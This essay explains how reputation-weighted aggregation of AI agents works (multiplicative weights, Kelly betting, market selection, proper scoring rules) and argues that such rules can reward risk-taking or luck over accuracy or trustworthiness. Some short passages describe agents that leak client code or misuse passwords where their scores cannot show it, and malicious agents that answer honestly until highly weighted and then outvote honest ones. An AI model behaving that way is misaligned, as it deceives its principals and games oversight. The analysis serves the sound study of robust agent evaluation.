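# Does reputation-weighted aggregation select trustworthy AI agents or risk-takers?

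## What reputation-weighted aggregation is and what it could select for

Reputation-weighted aggregation combines the judgements of several agents, giving more weight to those with better records. The agents can be people, such as forecasters or traders, but increasingly they are AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The website FiveThirtyEight, for example, built its election forecasts from many polls and published scores for the pollsters. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) notes that a pollster's score was correlated with its influence on the forecast. Among AI agents, a common setting is multi-agent debate, in which several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own before a final rule merges the results. Some of these rules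 give every agent an equal vote. Others, described in *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), weight each agent by its performance on earlier tasks.

Such a rule doesn't require anyone to know in advance which agents are good. All agents can start with equal weight, which then changes with their results. But the rule uses only results, and an agent can get good results for quite different reasons.

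### A system with three agents

Suppose three agents each estimate the probability that a software patch will pass its tests. A reports 0.9, B reports 0.6 and C reports 0.3. Each agent has a weight, which is its share of influence on the combined answer, and every weight starts at one third. The weighted average of the reports is 0.6. The patch passes, and the system updates the weights before the next patch. There are four common ways to do this.

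One way to update the weights is to multiply each by a number that depends on how well the agent did. In the simplest version, that number is the probability the agent gave to what actually happened. If three equally weighted agents gave it probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the system multiplies their weights by those numbers and rescales them to sum to one, which gives one half, one third and one sixth. If the same three reports came in again, the combined forecast would be 0.7.

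A betting market can do this without anyone designing it. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes a model in which traders buy claims that pay one unit if an event occurs. The price of a claim is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. When the event occurs, each trader's share of total wealth is multiplied by the ratio of that trader's belief to the price. If agent A's belief is 0.9 and the price is 0.6, A's share grows 1.5 times, from one third to one half, as A's weight did above.

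Computer scientists often prefer gentler multipliers. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) describes a system that predicts whether a stock will rise or fall by following the weighted majority of n experts. Each day, the system multiplies the weight of every expert who was wrong by 1 − η, where η is at most one half. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the system makes at most 2(1 + η)m + (2 ln n)/η mistakes, whatever the stock does. A variant named Hedge multiplies by exp(−η × loss), where the loss can be any penalty for a bad forecast. The guarantees apply to the combined answer and hold regardless of why the best expert did best.

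Another approach is to add up points. In the simplest version, described in *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007), an agent's reputation score is its number of positive ratings minus its number of negative ones. The agent cannot spend this score, whereas a credit balance rises and falls with results and may be spendable. Under the points rule, a more active agent can outscore a more reliable one. An agent with 1,000 good ratings and 200 bad ones scores 800, while an agent with 100 good ratings and no bad ones scores 100.

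Averaging the ratings removes that advantage, since the busy agent now scores 0.83 and the spotless one 1, but a newcomer with a single good rating also scores 1. Beta Reputation, an older scheme that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison, treats the ratings as evidence about an unknown probability of good behaviour. If every probability is initially equally likely, the score is (good ratings + 1)/(all ratings + 2), so the newcomer gets 0.67 and the spotless veteran 0.99. With any kind of average, each new rating has less effect as ratings accumulate. Under simple averaging, an agent with 99 good ratings that then fails once drops from 1 to 0.99, however much harm the failure did.

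Finally, a system can weight agents by stake, an asset that an agent puts up and can lose. In the wagering mechanisms that Freeman and colleagues build on, each agent submits a probability and a wager, which is the most it can lose. If the wagers are scaled to sum to one, an agent gets back its wager multiplied by (1 − its forecast loss + the wager-weighted average forecast loss), so it gains whenever it forecasts better than that average. Other stake systems ignore forecasts and only take away part of the stake as a penalty for misconduct or failure, which is called slashing. In both kinds of system, an agent can bring in weight from outside. If it arrives with ten times the stake of another agent, it has ten times that agent's weight before making its first forecast.

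The table shows the three agents' weights after the patch passes. Each agent begins with ten points under the points rule and nine good ratings out of ten under averaging. Both rules count a report as good if it was on the right side of one half. The stake row uses the wagering payout just described, with squared error as the loss.

| Rule | A (reported 0.9) | B (reported 0.6) | C (reported 0.3) |
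|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by the probability given | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| Add points | 35.5% | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| Average the ratings | 34.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |
| Stake, with wagering payout | 40.3% | 35.3% | 24.3% |

Multiplication moves weight fastest here. The two counting rules treat A and B alike, because a good-or-bad rating discards how confident each agent was.

### Accuracy and risk

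Did A deserve to gain the most? That depends on how often patches like this one pass. The usual measure of an agent's accuracy is relative entropy, which compares its probabilities with the true ones. For an event with true probability q, an agent that believes p has relative entropy

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so lower is better. If such patches pass 70 per cent of the time, B's report of 0.6 has a divergence of 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4), or about 0.022. A's report of 0.9 has a divergence of about 0.154, seven times as much. B was more accurate, but A got more weight. A single outcome is not enough to distinguish a good forecast from an overconfident one that happened to be right.

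The operators of a real system don't know q, so the system scores reports against outcomes instead. A scoring rule is proper if an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it truly believes. Two proper rules are common. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the report and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0 and a lower score is better. An agent that believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 if it reports 0.7 and 0.30 if it reports 1, so exaggerating worsens its score. If the system used the absolute difference instead, the expected scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, and the agent would do best by reporting 1.

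On average, an agent's logarithmic score falls short of a perfectly informed agent's by exactly its relative entropy. The logarithmic score is also harsher than the Brier score, whose worst possible value is 1. An agent that gives probability zero to something that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, and under the multiplying rule its weight drops to zero permanently.

An agent's risk attitude determines how much it puts at risk given its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. Economists describe risk attitude by the curvature of a utility function, which gives the value an agent places on each level of wealth w. In a standard family with constant relative risk aversion, utility is w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and a higher γ means more caution. At γ = 1, where this formula is undefined, utility is the logarithm of w. An agent with one of these utility functions stakes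 the same fraction of its wealth on a given bet whether it is rich or poor.

Suppose several such agents are offered an even-money bet that they all correctly believe they will win 60 per cent of the time. The logarithmic agent stakes 20 per cent of its wealth, which gamblers call the Kelly bet. With the same belief, an agent with γ = 2 stakes about 10 per cent, one with γ = ½ about 38 per cent, and one with γ = 0 everything it has. An agent that only reports probabilities can also gamble, for example by reporting 0.95 when it believes 0.7, which makes its gain or loss of weight larger.

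### Four ways to hold a high weight

Suppose each patch has a 70% chance of passing, and 70 of the next 100 pass. One agent reports 0.7 every time and another reports 0.5. Under the rule that multiplies an agent's weight by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, the first agent ends with about 3,700 times the weight of the second. The difference is entirely due to accuracy, because the first agent did not exaggerate and its luck was average. But that agent could also be passing the client's private code to a competitor, and this would not affect its forecasting record.

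An agent can also gain more credit than another by taking more risk, even if it knows no more. Two agents could hold the same correct belief about that even-money bet and each win exactly 60 times out of 100. The one that stakes 2 per cent of its credit each time would finish with 1.5 times its starting credit, and the one that stakes 20 per cent would finish with 7.5 times.

With enough agents, one can earn a high reputation by luck alone, without knowledge or boldness. If 1,024 agents answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one of them gets all ten right. That agent then ranks first under any rule that rewards correct answers.

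The remaining case is an agent of average accuracy and luck that finds a client's password in a log file and reports it. The client gives it the highest rating. The agent does the same on another job, where the password is worth money and nobody would notice if the agent misused it. This agent earned its weight through good conduct, and it behaves that way whether or not it is rewarded.

Trustworthiness of that sort is easy to confuse with reliability. Jøsang treats reputation as a collective measure of trustworthiness in the sense of reliability, meaning how likely others think an agent is to do what they depend on it to do. Most philosophers require more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, a trustworthy person must at least be competent and willing to do what others trust them to do, and many accounts add that the willingness must come from the right kind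 of motive. On the same entry's account, the more we monitor and constrain someone, the less we are trusting them.

Motives are hard to establish in people and harder in language models, so trustworthiness is easier to define by conduct. An agent is trustworthy if it behaves well even when misconduct would benefit it and would not show in its score. Both conditions are needed, because an indifferent agent behaves well when it gains nothing from misconduct, and a purely selfish agent behaves well to protect its weight when misconduct would show in its score. A rule that uses only the score therefore cannot reward trustworthiness directly. At best it rewards things that tend to accompany trustworthiness. An agent that reports passwords only when the client is likely to find out would have the same weight as the agent described above.

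Zhang and colleagues give an example of how reputation weighting can fail. Ten agents have to find the centre of the circle x² − 6x + y² + 2y = 9. Seven answer correctly, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with high reputations answer (3, 1). A vote weighted by past record returns the wrong answer if the three together have more weight than the seven. If weights are equal within each group, each malicious agent needs only a little over 2.3 times the weight of an honest one, which it can earn by answering honestly until its reputation is high enough.

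### The market selection hypothesis

The hope that results will identify the right agents is much older than these systems. Mid-twentieth-century critics of economic theory objected that managers lacked the information and tools to maximise profits as textbooks described. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that economists didn't need to assume that managers maximise profits, because profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, however they made their choices. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might call them wise.

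Milton Friedman gave the argument its best-known form in 1953. A business may act from habit or by chance, but if its behaviour happens to match informed profit maximisation, it will prosper and gain the resources to expand. Otherwise it will tend to lose resources.

Both men were writing about firms and profits, and the argument was only later extended to beliefs. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), Blume and Easley, who coined the phrase "market selection hypothesis", find the argument about investors in 1960s work by Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner. Cootner's version closely resembles the multiplying rule. Traders who consistently forecast better than average accumulate wealth, so their forecasts count increasingly towards the price, which moves towards the true value. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley call the common attribution of this argument to Friedman incorrect.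 That seems a little strict, since he argued something similar about currencies. As The Market Monetarist's *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3* summarises it, speculators who buy overvalued currencies and sell undervalued ones make no money in the long run and soon have to find other work.

*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) investigates the hypothesis in its modern form, which is that markets favour traders with more accurate beliefs. Under this hypothesis, competition moves wealth, and influence with it, to the agents whose beliefs are closest to the truth, as measured by relative entropy. This is the claim to test, first for markets and then for AI agents whose weights depend on their results.

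Alchian himself made the weaker claim that a survivor only has to be better than its actual competitors, who may all be poor. He also thought that the more uncertain the world was, the more likely profits were to go to the "venturesome and lucky" and not to careful people who gather facts. To show what luck alone could produce, he borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is level with the loser again. After ten years, a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing, and in each of them one player would have been ahead for the entire decade. Alchian argued that nobody can infer anything about skill from such a record without knowing how many people started.

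## When wealth follows accuracy

The market selection hypothesis can be proved for agents that bet against each other and size their bets by a rule that John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. Wealth then moves to the agents whose beliefs are closest to the truth, and in the long run the market price forecasts almost as well as the best agent. The proofs take only a few lines of algebra, but they use assumptions that a real system may not meet.

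### The Kelly bet

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets. If the wire has no errors, the gambler should bet everything each time. If it sometimes has errors, betting everything still maximises the gambler's expected capital, but sooner or later it leads to ruin. Suppose the gambler wins 60 per cent of even-money bets and stakes everything 20 times in a row. The expected final capital is about 38 times the starting amount, but the gambler has only a 1 in 27,000 chance of winning every bet and otherwise ends with nothing.

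Kelly's gambler instead stakes the fraction that maximises the growth rate, which is the average change per bet in the logarithm of capital. Kelly used the logarithm because each bet multiplies the capital, so the logarithms of the multipliers add up, and by the law of large numbers their average settles at its expected value. This reasoning doesn't depend on how much the gambler values money. In an endless series of bets, this gambler eventually gets ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stays ahead. The argument requires the gambler to reinvest winnings. Kelly noted that a gambler who could bet only one dollar a week, without reinvesting, should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

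To find the right fraction, take a claim that costs m and pays 1 if an event happens. An agent believes that the event has probability p, which is higher than m, and spends a fraction f of its wealth on claims. If the event happens, its wealth grows by a factor of 1 − f + f/m. Otherwise it keeps 1 − f of its wealth. The expected logarithm of the factor is

p ln(1 − f + f/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

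f = (p − m)/(1 − m).

This is the Kelly bet. With p = 0.6 and m = 0.5, an agent stakes 20 per cent of its wealth, as in the earlier example of an even-money bet. An agent that thinks the price is too high bets against the event and, by the same calculation, stakes (m − p)/m of its wealth.

Substituting the Kelly bet into the two factors gives p/m if the event happens and (1 − p)/(1 − m) if it does not. In both cases, the agent's wealth is multiplied by the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, divided by the market's price for that outcome.

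### The price as a weighted average

When agents bet only against each other, the price has to settle where every bet finds a taker. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that it settles at the wealth-weighted average of beliefs, as in Blume and Easley's model. A quick way to see why is to note that the bets only move wealth around. Let agent i hold a share wᵢ of all wealth and believe pᵢ. If the event happens, its share becomes wᵢpᵢ/m. The new shares must still sum to one, so

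m = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

The three agents from the earlier example gave the patch probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of passing. If each starts with 100 credits, the price is 0.6. Agent A stakes 75 credits and gets 125 claims that each pay 1 credit if the patch passes. Agent C stakes 50 credits on failure, at 0.4 per claim, and also gets 125 claims, so the two sides match. Agent B agrees with the price and doesn't bet. When the patch passes, A has 150 credits, B has 100 and C has 50, the same shares that the multiplying rule produced. If the patch had failed, A would have had 25 credits and C 175.

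### Wealth as a Bayesian posterior

Suppose a statistician believes exactly one of the agents has the right probabilities, and gives agent i a prior probability wᵢ of being that agent. When the event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies wᵢ by pᵢ, the probability of the event if agent i is right, and divides by the overall probability of the event, m = Σ wᵢpᵢ. The result, wᵢpᵢ/m, is the same as the agent's new share of wealth. An agent's starting wealth therefore acts as a prior and its later wealth as a posterior, while the price is the forecast the statistician would make. Giving one agent ten times the starting stake of another amounts to assuming it is ten times as likely to be right.

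Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 equally wealthy agents, whose beliefs about an event's probability they drew at random between 0 and 1. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest agents were those who put its probability at about two thirds. The distribution of wealth closely matched a beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6, which is the posterior of a Bayesian who started out thinking every probability equally likely. The agents never changed their beliefs, so the market price followed the observed frequency only because wealth moved between them.

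The same equivalence can help score forecasters who revise their forecasts before the outcome is known. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) treats each forecasting model as a Kelly bettor and its bankroll as its credibility. In the paper's example, Bob and Alice forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob gives the home team chances of 80, 50, 50 and 80 per cent, and Alice gives 50, 50, 80 and 80. Their average Brier scores are equal. But if each starts with $50 and they bet against each other throughout, Alice wins a net $9.45 from Bob, because she reached each new view a quarter before he did. The final amounts don't depend on who wins the game, since their bets cancel out once they agree.

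### A limit on the market's losses

How much worse can the price be than the best agent's forecasts? Give the market a logarithmic loss each round, equal to minus the logarithm of the price it put on the actual outcome. Let L be the total of these losses, and let Lᵢ be the same total for agent i's own probabilities. Agent i's share of wealth grows each round by the ratio of its probability to the price, so after any number of rounds its share is

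wᵢ exp(L − Lᵢ).

No share can exceed one. Taking logarithms gives

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

If n agents start with equal shares, the market's total loss therefore exceeds the best agent's by at most ln n. Learning theorists call this excess "regret". For 1,000 agents, it is at most 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), however long the market runs. Over 10,000 rounds, that averages less than 0.001 nats a round.

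The proof assumes nothing about the probabilities of events, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The market can fall behind an agent only by making that agent richer, and no agent can own more than the market's total wealth. But the bound compares the market only with the agents in it. If all of them forecast badly, the price may be bad too.

### The learning rate

The market's updates are a special case of the multiplicative weights method that Arora and colleagues survey. Hedge multiplies each agent's weight by exp(−η × loss), where η is the learning rate. With logarithmic loss and η = 1, this multiplier is the probability that the agent gave to the outcome. Bayes' rule is therefore multiplicative weights with a learning rate of one. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) also derives this identity.

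η sets how much a single result counts. In the patch example, A's weight rose to 50 per cent. It would have risen to only 42 per cent with η = ½, and to 64 per cent with η = 2, as if the patch had passed twice. A low η makes the weights less sensitive to luck, but they also take proportionally longer to shift towards a better agent. With η = 0.1, the shift takes ten times as long as with η = 1.

The safe rate depends on how the system measures loss. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) starts from a standard result that limits regret to (ln n)/η if exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the forecast. Logarithmic loss meets this condition at η = 1, which gives the ln n bound again. Squared error, for forecasts between 0 and 1, meets it at η = ½, which gives a bound of 2 ln n.

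Absolute error doesn't meet the condition at any positive rate. For losses between 0 and 1, a theorem by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, which *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates, limits regret over T rounds to

(ln n)/η + Tη/8.

The first term is large when the learning rate is too low, and the second when it is too high. The best choice is η = √(8 ln n/T), which gives a limit of √((T/2) ln n). With ten agents and 10,000 rounds, the learning rate is about 0.04 and the regret for absolute error is at most 107. The limits are 2.3 for logarithmic loss and 4.6 for squared error. The units differ, but only the limit for absolute error grows with the number of rounds.

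### Who ends up with the wealth

The regret bound protects the combined forecast without identifying a winner. For that, suppose that the event has the same true probability q in every round. When agents i and j both place Kelly bets, the price cancels out of the ratio of their wealth. Each round, the logarithm of that ratio changes on average by

q ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) + (1 − q) ln((1 − pᵢ)/(1 − pⱼ)),

which is j's relative entropy minus i's. By the law of large numbers, the more accurate agent's lead grows without limit. Kets, Pennock and colleagues, in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, use this argument to prove that the most accurate agent ends up with all the wealth, with probability one, although this can fail if agents stake only a small fraction of the Kelly bet. Language models have shown a similar pattern in a 40-round betting market, where, according to *Information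 Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the agent with the cleanest information always took at least 99.9 per cent of the wealth.

The result applies to accuracy measured by relative entropy, and other measures can rank forecasters differently. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes an event with three outcomes whose true probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The market's prices are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and a forecaster's probabilities are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The forecaster has a better expected Brier score than the market but loses 28 per cent of its wealth on average through Kelly betting. The paper presents this as a case of an accurate forecaster losing money. By relative entropy, though, the forecaster is less accurate, at 2.09 against the market's 1.46, because it gave the most likely outcome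 only 4 per cent, so the theory predicts its loss.

### How long it takes

Suppose an event happens in 75 per cent of rounds, and one agent always forecasts 0.8 while another always forecasts 0.6. The ratio of the first agent's wealth to the second's rises by a third each time the event happens and halves each time it doesn't. Three successes and one failure multiply the ratio by about 1.19, so its natural logarithm grows by about 0.0425 a round on average. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the ratio takes about 108 rounds on average to grow 100-fold.

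Odds of 100 to 1 are a sensible threshold. If the second agent's forecasts were exactly right, the first would have at most a 1 per cent chance of ever getting 100 times ahead. *Optimal Priors for Betting Tests with Bounded Payoffs* (2026) applies the same principle to statistical tests that reject a hypothesis once the wealth of someone betting against it has grown by a factor of 1/α. If the hypothesis is true, this happens with probability at most α.

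Luck can cause large deviations from the average of 108 rounds, because the standard deviation of the change in a single round is about 0.42 nats, ten times the average gain. After 108 rounds, the agent that reports 0.6 still has roughly a one in six chance of being ahead.

Better forecasters are much harder to separate. The table shows the average time a perfect forecaster, which always predicts 0.75, takes to become 100 times as wealthy as others.

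| Other agent's forecast | Perfect forecaster's gain per round (nats) | Rounds to reach 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.050 | 92 |
| 0.80 | 0.0074 | 620 |
| 0.70 | 0.0062 | 750 |
| 0.74 | 0.00026 | 17,600 |

For small errors, halving a rival's error roughly quadruples the time an accurate agent needs to pull ahead. An agent that made 20 such forecasts a day would need about two years and five months to get 100 times ahead of a rival that said 0.74. The delay hardly affects the combined forecast, since 0.74 is almost as good as 0.75. It matters more if someone reads the weights as a ranking of the agents.

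Other scoring methods have the same problem. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, considers Brier scores on questions whose true probability is one half. A forecaster who is off by 0.1 each time still has a 16 per cent chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2 per cent chance over 400. MacKay won his mathematics department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 World Cup, which had 64 matches, by an average of 0.002 points. He estimates that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, and concludes that he probably got lucky.

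Beuoy's simulations of a game like volleyball also show that credibility changes slowly. One model correctly gave a team a 50 per cent chance of winning each point, while another gave it 53 per cent. After a whole game, the correct model had the larger bankroll only 55 per cent of the time.

### What the proofs assume

These results depend on every agent placing the Kelly bet and reporting honestly, the system observing the outcomes, and the set of agents staying the same.

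An agent's wealth follows Bayes' rule, changing by the ratio of its belief to the price, only if the agent stakes the Kelly amount. Language models don't reliably do this. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five leading models of early 2026 bet on a season of English football, five times each. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in 9 of the 25 runs the model placed its bets without using Kelly staking or any other principled rule, and in 7 it wrote code for Kelly staking that it never used. One model, Kimi K2.5, accidentally put 98 per cent of its remaining money on a single match.

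The Kelly formula also treats the price as fixed. An agent with half of all the wealth moves the price against itself when it bets, so it may do better by betting less. A system can avoid both problems by collecting the agents' probabilities and multiplying the weights itself, so that no agent has to choose a stake.

The ln n bound applies to the probabilities agents bet on or report, even if they privately believe something else. Suppose the true frequency is 0.75 and the best-informed agent knows this but reports 0.95. The bound still holds, but it compares the market with a report of 0.95, not with the agent's true belief. An agent that honestly reports 0.6 would be 100 times ahead of the exaggerator after about 26 rounds on average.

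Each update also requires an outcome, which determines the probability to use. If the system receives only one outcome in ten, at random, the 108 rounds in the earlier example become about 1,080. Some systems never receive the outcome and use a judge's verdict instead, perhaps from another language model. The same algebra applies, but wealth then goes to the agent that best predicts the judge's verdicts.

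The regret bound assumes that every agent has a share at the start and that these shares sum to one. An agent that joins later must get its share from the others. Mourtada and Maillard show that this need not add much loss. If a single agent joins in round 1,000 and the system runs until round 10,000, one of their methods ensures that the system's total logarithmic loss since the agent joined exceeds the agent's own by at most about 9.2 nats.

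A change inside an existing agent is harder to handle, because the agent's weight still reflects its old record. Suppose the agents that forecast 0.8 and 0.6 swapped models after one had reached 100 times the other's weight. The worse forecaster would then have nearly all the weight, and the two weights would take another 108 rounds on average to become equal.

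## When the size of bets matters more than accuracy

The proofs that wealth follows accuracy assume that every agent places the Kelly bet. If agents choose other stakes, an agent that knows the true probability can lose nearly all its weight to one that doesn't.

### Three bettors

Suppose a bookmaker repeatedly offers even-money bets on an event whose true probability is 0.6. Three agents start with equal credit, and each stakes a fixed fraction of its current credit every round. The first two correctly believe the probability is 0.6. The first is an over-bettor, an agent that stakes more than the Kelly bet for its beliefs, and it stakes 50 per cent. The second stakes the Kelly bet of 20 per cent. The third wrongly believes the probability is 0.55 and stakes 10 per cent, the Kelly bet for that belief.

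An agent that stakes a fraction f has a growth rate of

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The table gives each agent's growth rate and its credit after 100 rounds, as a multiple of its starting credit. The typical figure is for 60 wins.

| Agent | Belief | Stake | Growth rate | Expected credit | Typical credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-bettor | 0.60 | 50% | −0.034 | 13,800 | 0.03 |
| Kelly bettor | 0.60 | 20% | +0.020 | 50 | 7.5 |
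| Less accurate agent | 0.55 | 10% | +0.015 | 7 | 4.5 |

In a typical run, the less accurate agent finishes with about 135 times as much credit as the over-bettor. The over-bettor needs at least 66 wins to finish ahead, which has a probability of 13 per cent, and this probability falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows. Any accurate agent that stakes more than about 39 per cent of its credit loses credit in the long run. Even an agent that believed 0.44, and so bet 12 per cent of its credit on the wrong side, would lose credit more slowly than the over-bettor.

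### Why expected and typical wealth differ

The over-bettor has by far the highest expected credit. Each round multiplies its credit by 1.5 with probability 0.6 and by 0.5 with probability 0.4, for an average multiple of 1.1. The rounds are independent, so the expected multiple after 100 of them is 1.1 to the power of 100, or about 13,800. But one win and one loss together multiply its credit by 0.75. A typical run contains 40 such pairs and 20 more wins, which are too few to recover the losses.

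The high average comes from very rare runs. About half of it comes from runs with at least 82 wins, which happen about once in 500,000 attempts. An over-bettor with exactly 82 wins would have a billion times its starting credit. More wins always mean more credit, and the median number of wins is 60, so the typical figures in the table are also medians. Larger winnings in the rare runs would not change these medians.

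*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) shows that when an agent with constant relative risk aversion maximises expected utility over a long series of bets, one frequency of good and bad rounds dominates the calculation, and the best choice is the Kelly bet for that frequency. It is the true frequency only for an agent with logarithmic utility. In this example, where the true win rate is 60 per cent, an agent with γ = ½ bets as a Kelly bettor would if it expected to win 69 per cent of the time, and a more cautious agent with γ = 2 bets as if it expected to win 55 per cent.

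So an agent that knows the truth but is cautious places almost exactly the same bets as the less accurate agent in the table, and nobody could tell which is which from any record of their results.

### Selection by implied belief

At even odds, a Kelly bettor with belief p stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of its credit. Any stake f therefore implies a belief of (1 + f)/2, whether or not the agent holds it. The over-bettor's stake implies a belief of 0.75. *Investing is Compression* (Stiffelman, 2026) shows that when the odds match the market's probabilities, an agent's growth rate is the market's relative entropy minus the relative entropy of the agent's implied belief.

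Here the market's probability is 0.5, which has a relative entropy of 0.020. The over-bettor's implied belief has a relative entropy of 0.054, and 0.020 − 0.054 gives the −0.034 in the table. For the third agent, the calculation is 0.020 − 0.005 = 0.015. Wealth still follows accuracy in the sense that it follows the accuracy of the bets. An agent with accurate beliefs makes accurate bets only if it has the right risk attitude.

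The same holds when agents trade with each other and set the price themselves. Staking half of one's wealth at even odds is equivalent to putting 75 per cent of it on the event and 25 per cent against, because equal holdings on both sides cancel out. Suppose the over-bettor keeps to that split whatever the price, and the less accurate agent keeps to 55 and 45 per cent. The price is then the wealth-weighted average of 0.75 and 0.55, and the earlier algebra applies with these splits in place of beliefs. The less accurate agent becomes 100 times as rich as the over-bettor in about 94 rounds on average. The price settles at 0.55, even though the over-bettor knew it should be 0.6. If a Kelly bettor joins them, it ends up with all the wealth and the price settles at 0.6.

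Blume and Easley proved a general result of this kind in 1992 and summarised it in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007). If one agent's rule for saving and betting gives its share of wealth the highest expected growth rate, that agent eventually owns everything and sets the price alone. When all agents save at the same rate, the winning rule is to divide bets in proportion to the true probabilities, as an agent with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility does. If no agent follows this rule, the winner need not be the most accurate one. A rational agent, meaning one that has correct beliefs and makes the best choices for its own preferences, can still lose everything to agents whose rules no rational agent would follow.

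Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, proves a similar result for populations. If one population maximises expected logarithmic utility and another has a different attitude to risk, the second almost certainly becomes vanishingly small relative to the first.

The condition about saving is important. If the Kelly bettor in the table withdrew 1 per cent of its credit each round to pay for computing, its growth rate would fall to 0.010, and the less accurate agent would overtake it. Blume and Easley's 1992 result takes saving rates as given, but the conclusion about risk attitude is different in models where agents choose how much to save.

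### Mistaken traders who take more risk

If rational agents are more cautious than a Kelly bettor, a mistake that makes an agent bolder can help it accumulate wealth. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) studies "noise traders" who misjudge how variable returns are. These traders take too much risk and consume more than rational investors. Even so, they can earn higher expected returns than rational investors with similar risk aversion, and the probability that they eventually hold a large share of all wealth can be close to one.

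A standard approximation for small bets shows how a mistake can raise growth. An investor's preferred stake is roughly the expected profit per unit staked, divided by γ times the variance, where γ measures risk aversion. With γ = 1, this is the Kelly bet. A rational investor with γ = 4 stakes a quarter of that and gets about 44 per cent of the maximum growth rate. If the investor instead thinks the variance is half its true value, they stake half the Kelly bet and get about 75 per cent.

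De Long and colleagues assume that noise traders' purchases don't affect prices. Blume and Easley object that such traders are not really trading with anyone. If noise traders came to own most of a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and better-informed traders could profit by betting against them. This is a good objection for markets, but the assumption may suit some credit systems better. If an operator doubles whatever an agent stakes on each patch that passes its tests, the agents' stakes don't change the odds, and nobody profits from an over-bettor's mistakes.

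The second disagreement is about luck. De Long and colleagues argue that separate risks can ruin individual noise traders while the group's share of wealth rises, because a few of them do extremely well. Blume and Easley reply that this depends on whether the number of traders or the length of time is taken to infinity first. With infinitely many traders, the group's average wealth equals its expected wealth in every round, so there are always a few lucky traders. But any fixed number of traders, however large, will together end up with almost nothing if enough time passes. Blume and Easley consider this second calculation correct because no real economy has infinitely many traders.

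Real economies also don't last forever. Suppose 1,000 over-bettors and 1,000 Kelly bettors each bet on their own separate events, at the odds in the table. After 100 rounds, one or two of the over-bettors would probably have won at least 75 times. An over-bettor with 75 wins would have about 480,000 times their starting credit, almost ten times as much as all the Kelly bettors combined. But after 5,000 rounds, the Kelly bettors would almost certainly hold nearly all the credit. A system with thousands of agents and a hundred scored tasks each is closer to De Long and colleagues' case than to Blume and Easley's.

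### Credit that adds up

The Kelly bettor's advantage comes from compounding. Suppose instead that every agent may stake up to 10 credits a round, whatever its balance, and that the system adds its winnings or subtracts its losses. The three agents stake the same fractions as before, but of the 10-credit limit, so they stake 5, 2 and 1 credits. With 60 wins and 40 losses, they gain 100, 40 and 20 credits, which are both their mean and median gains. The over-bettor now comes first, and an agent that staked all 10 credits every round would gain 200.

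By the law of large numbers, an agent's average gain per round approaches its expected gain over many rounds. Additive credit with limited stakes therefore favours agents that maximise expected credit and ignore risk. It also gives them little reason to be accurate. If two agents both stake the limit, one that believes the probability is 0.51 does exactly as well as one that knows it is 0.6, because both bet on the right side of the price.

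Agents need enough credit to get through a losing streak. One that starts with 10 credits and stakes 5 a round has a 44 per cent chance of eventually running out. If it starts with 100 credits, the chance is 0.03 per cent.

Both systems favour agents that maximise the expected value of whatever adds up from round to round, which is the credit itself when credit is additive and its logarithm when credit compounds. Hedge adds up forecast losses, so it favours agents with the lowest expected loss. Under a proper rule such as the Brier score, exaggerating reduces an agent's weight on average. An operator who chooses the accounting rule therefore also chooses which risk attitude will win.

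### An auction with additive accounts

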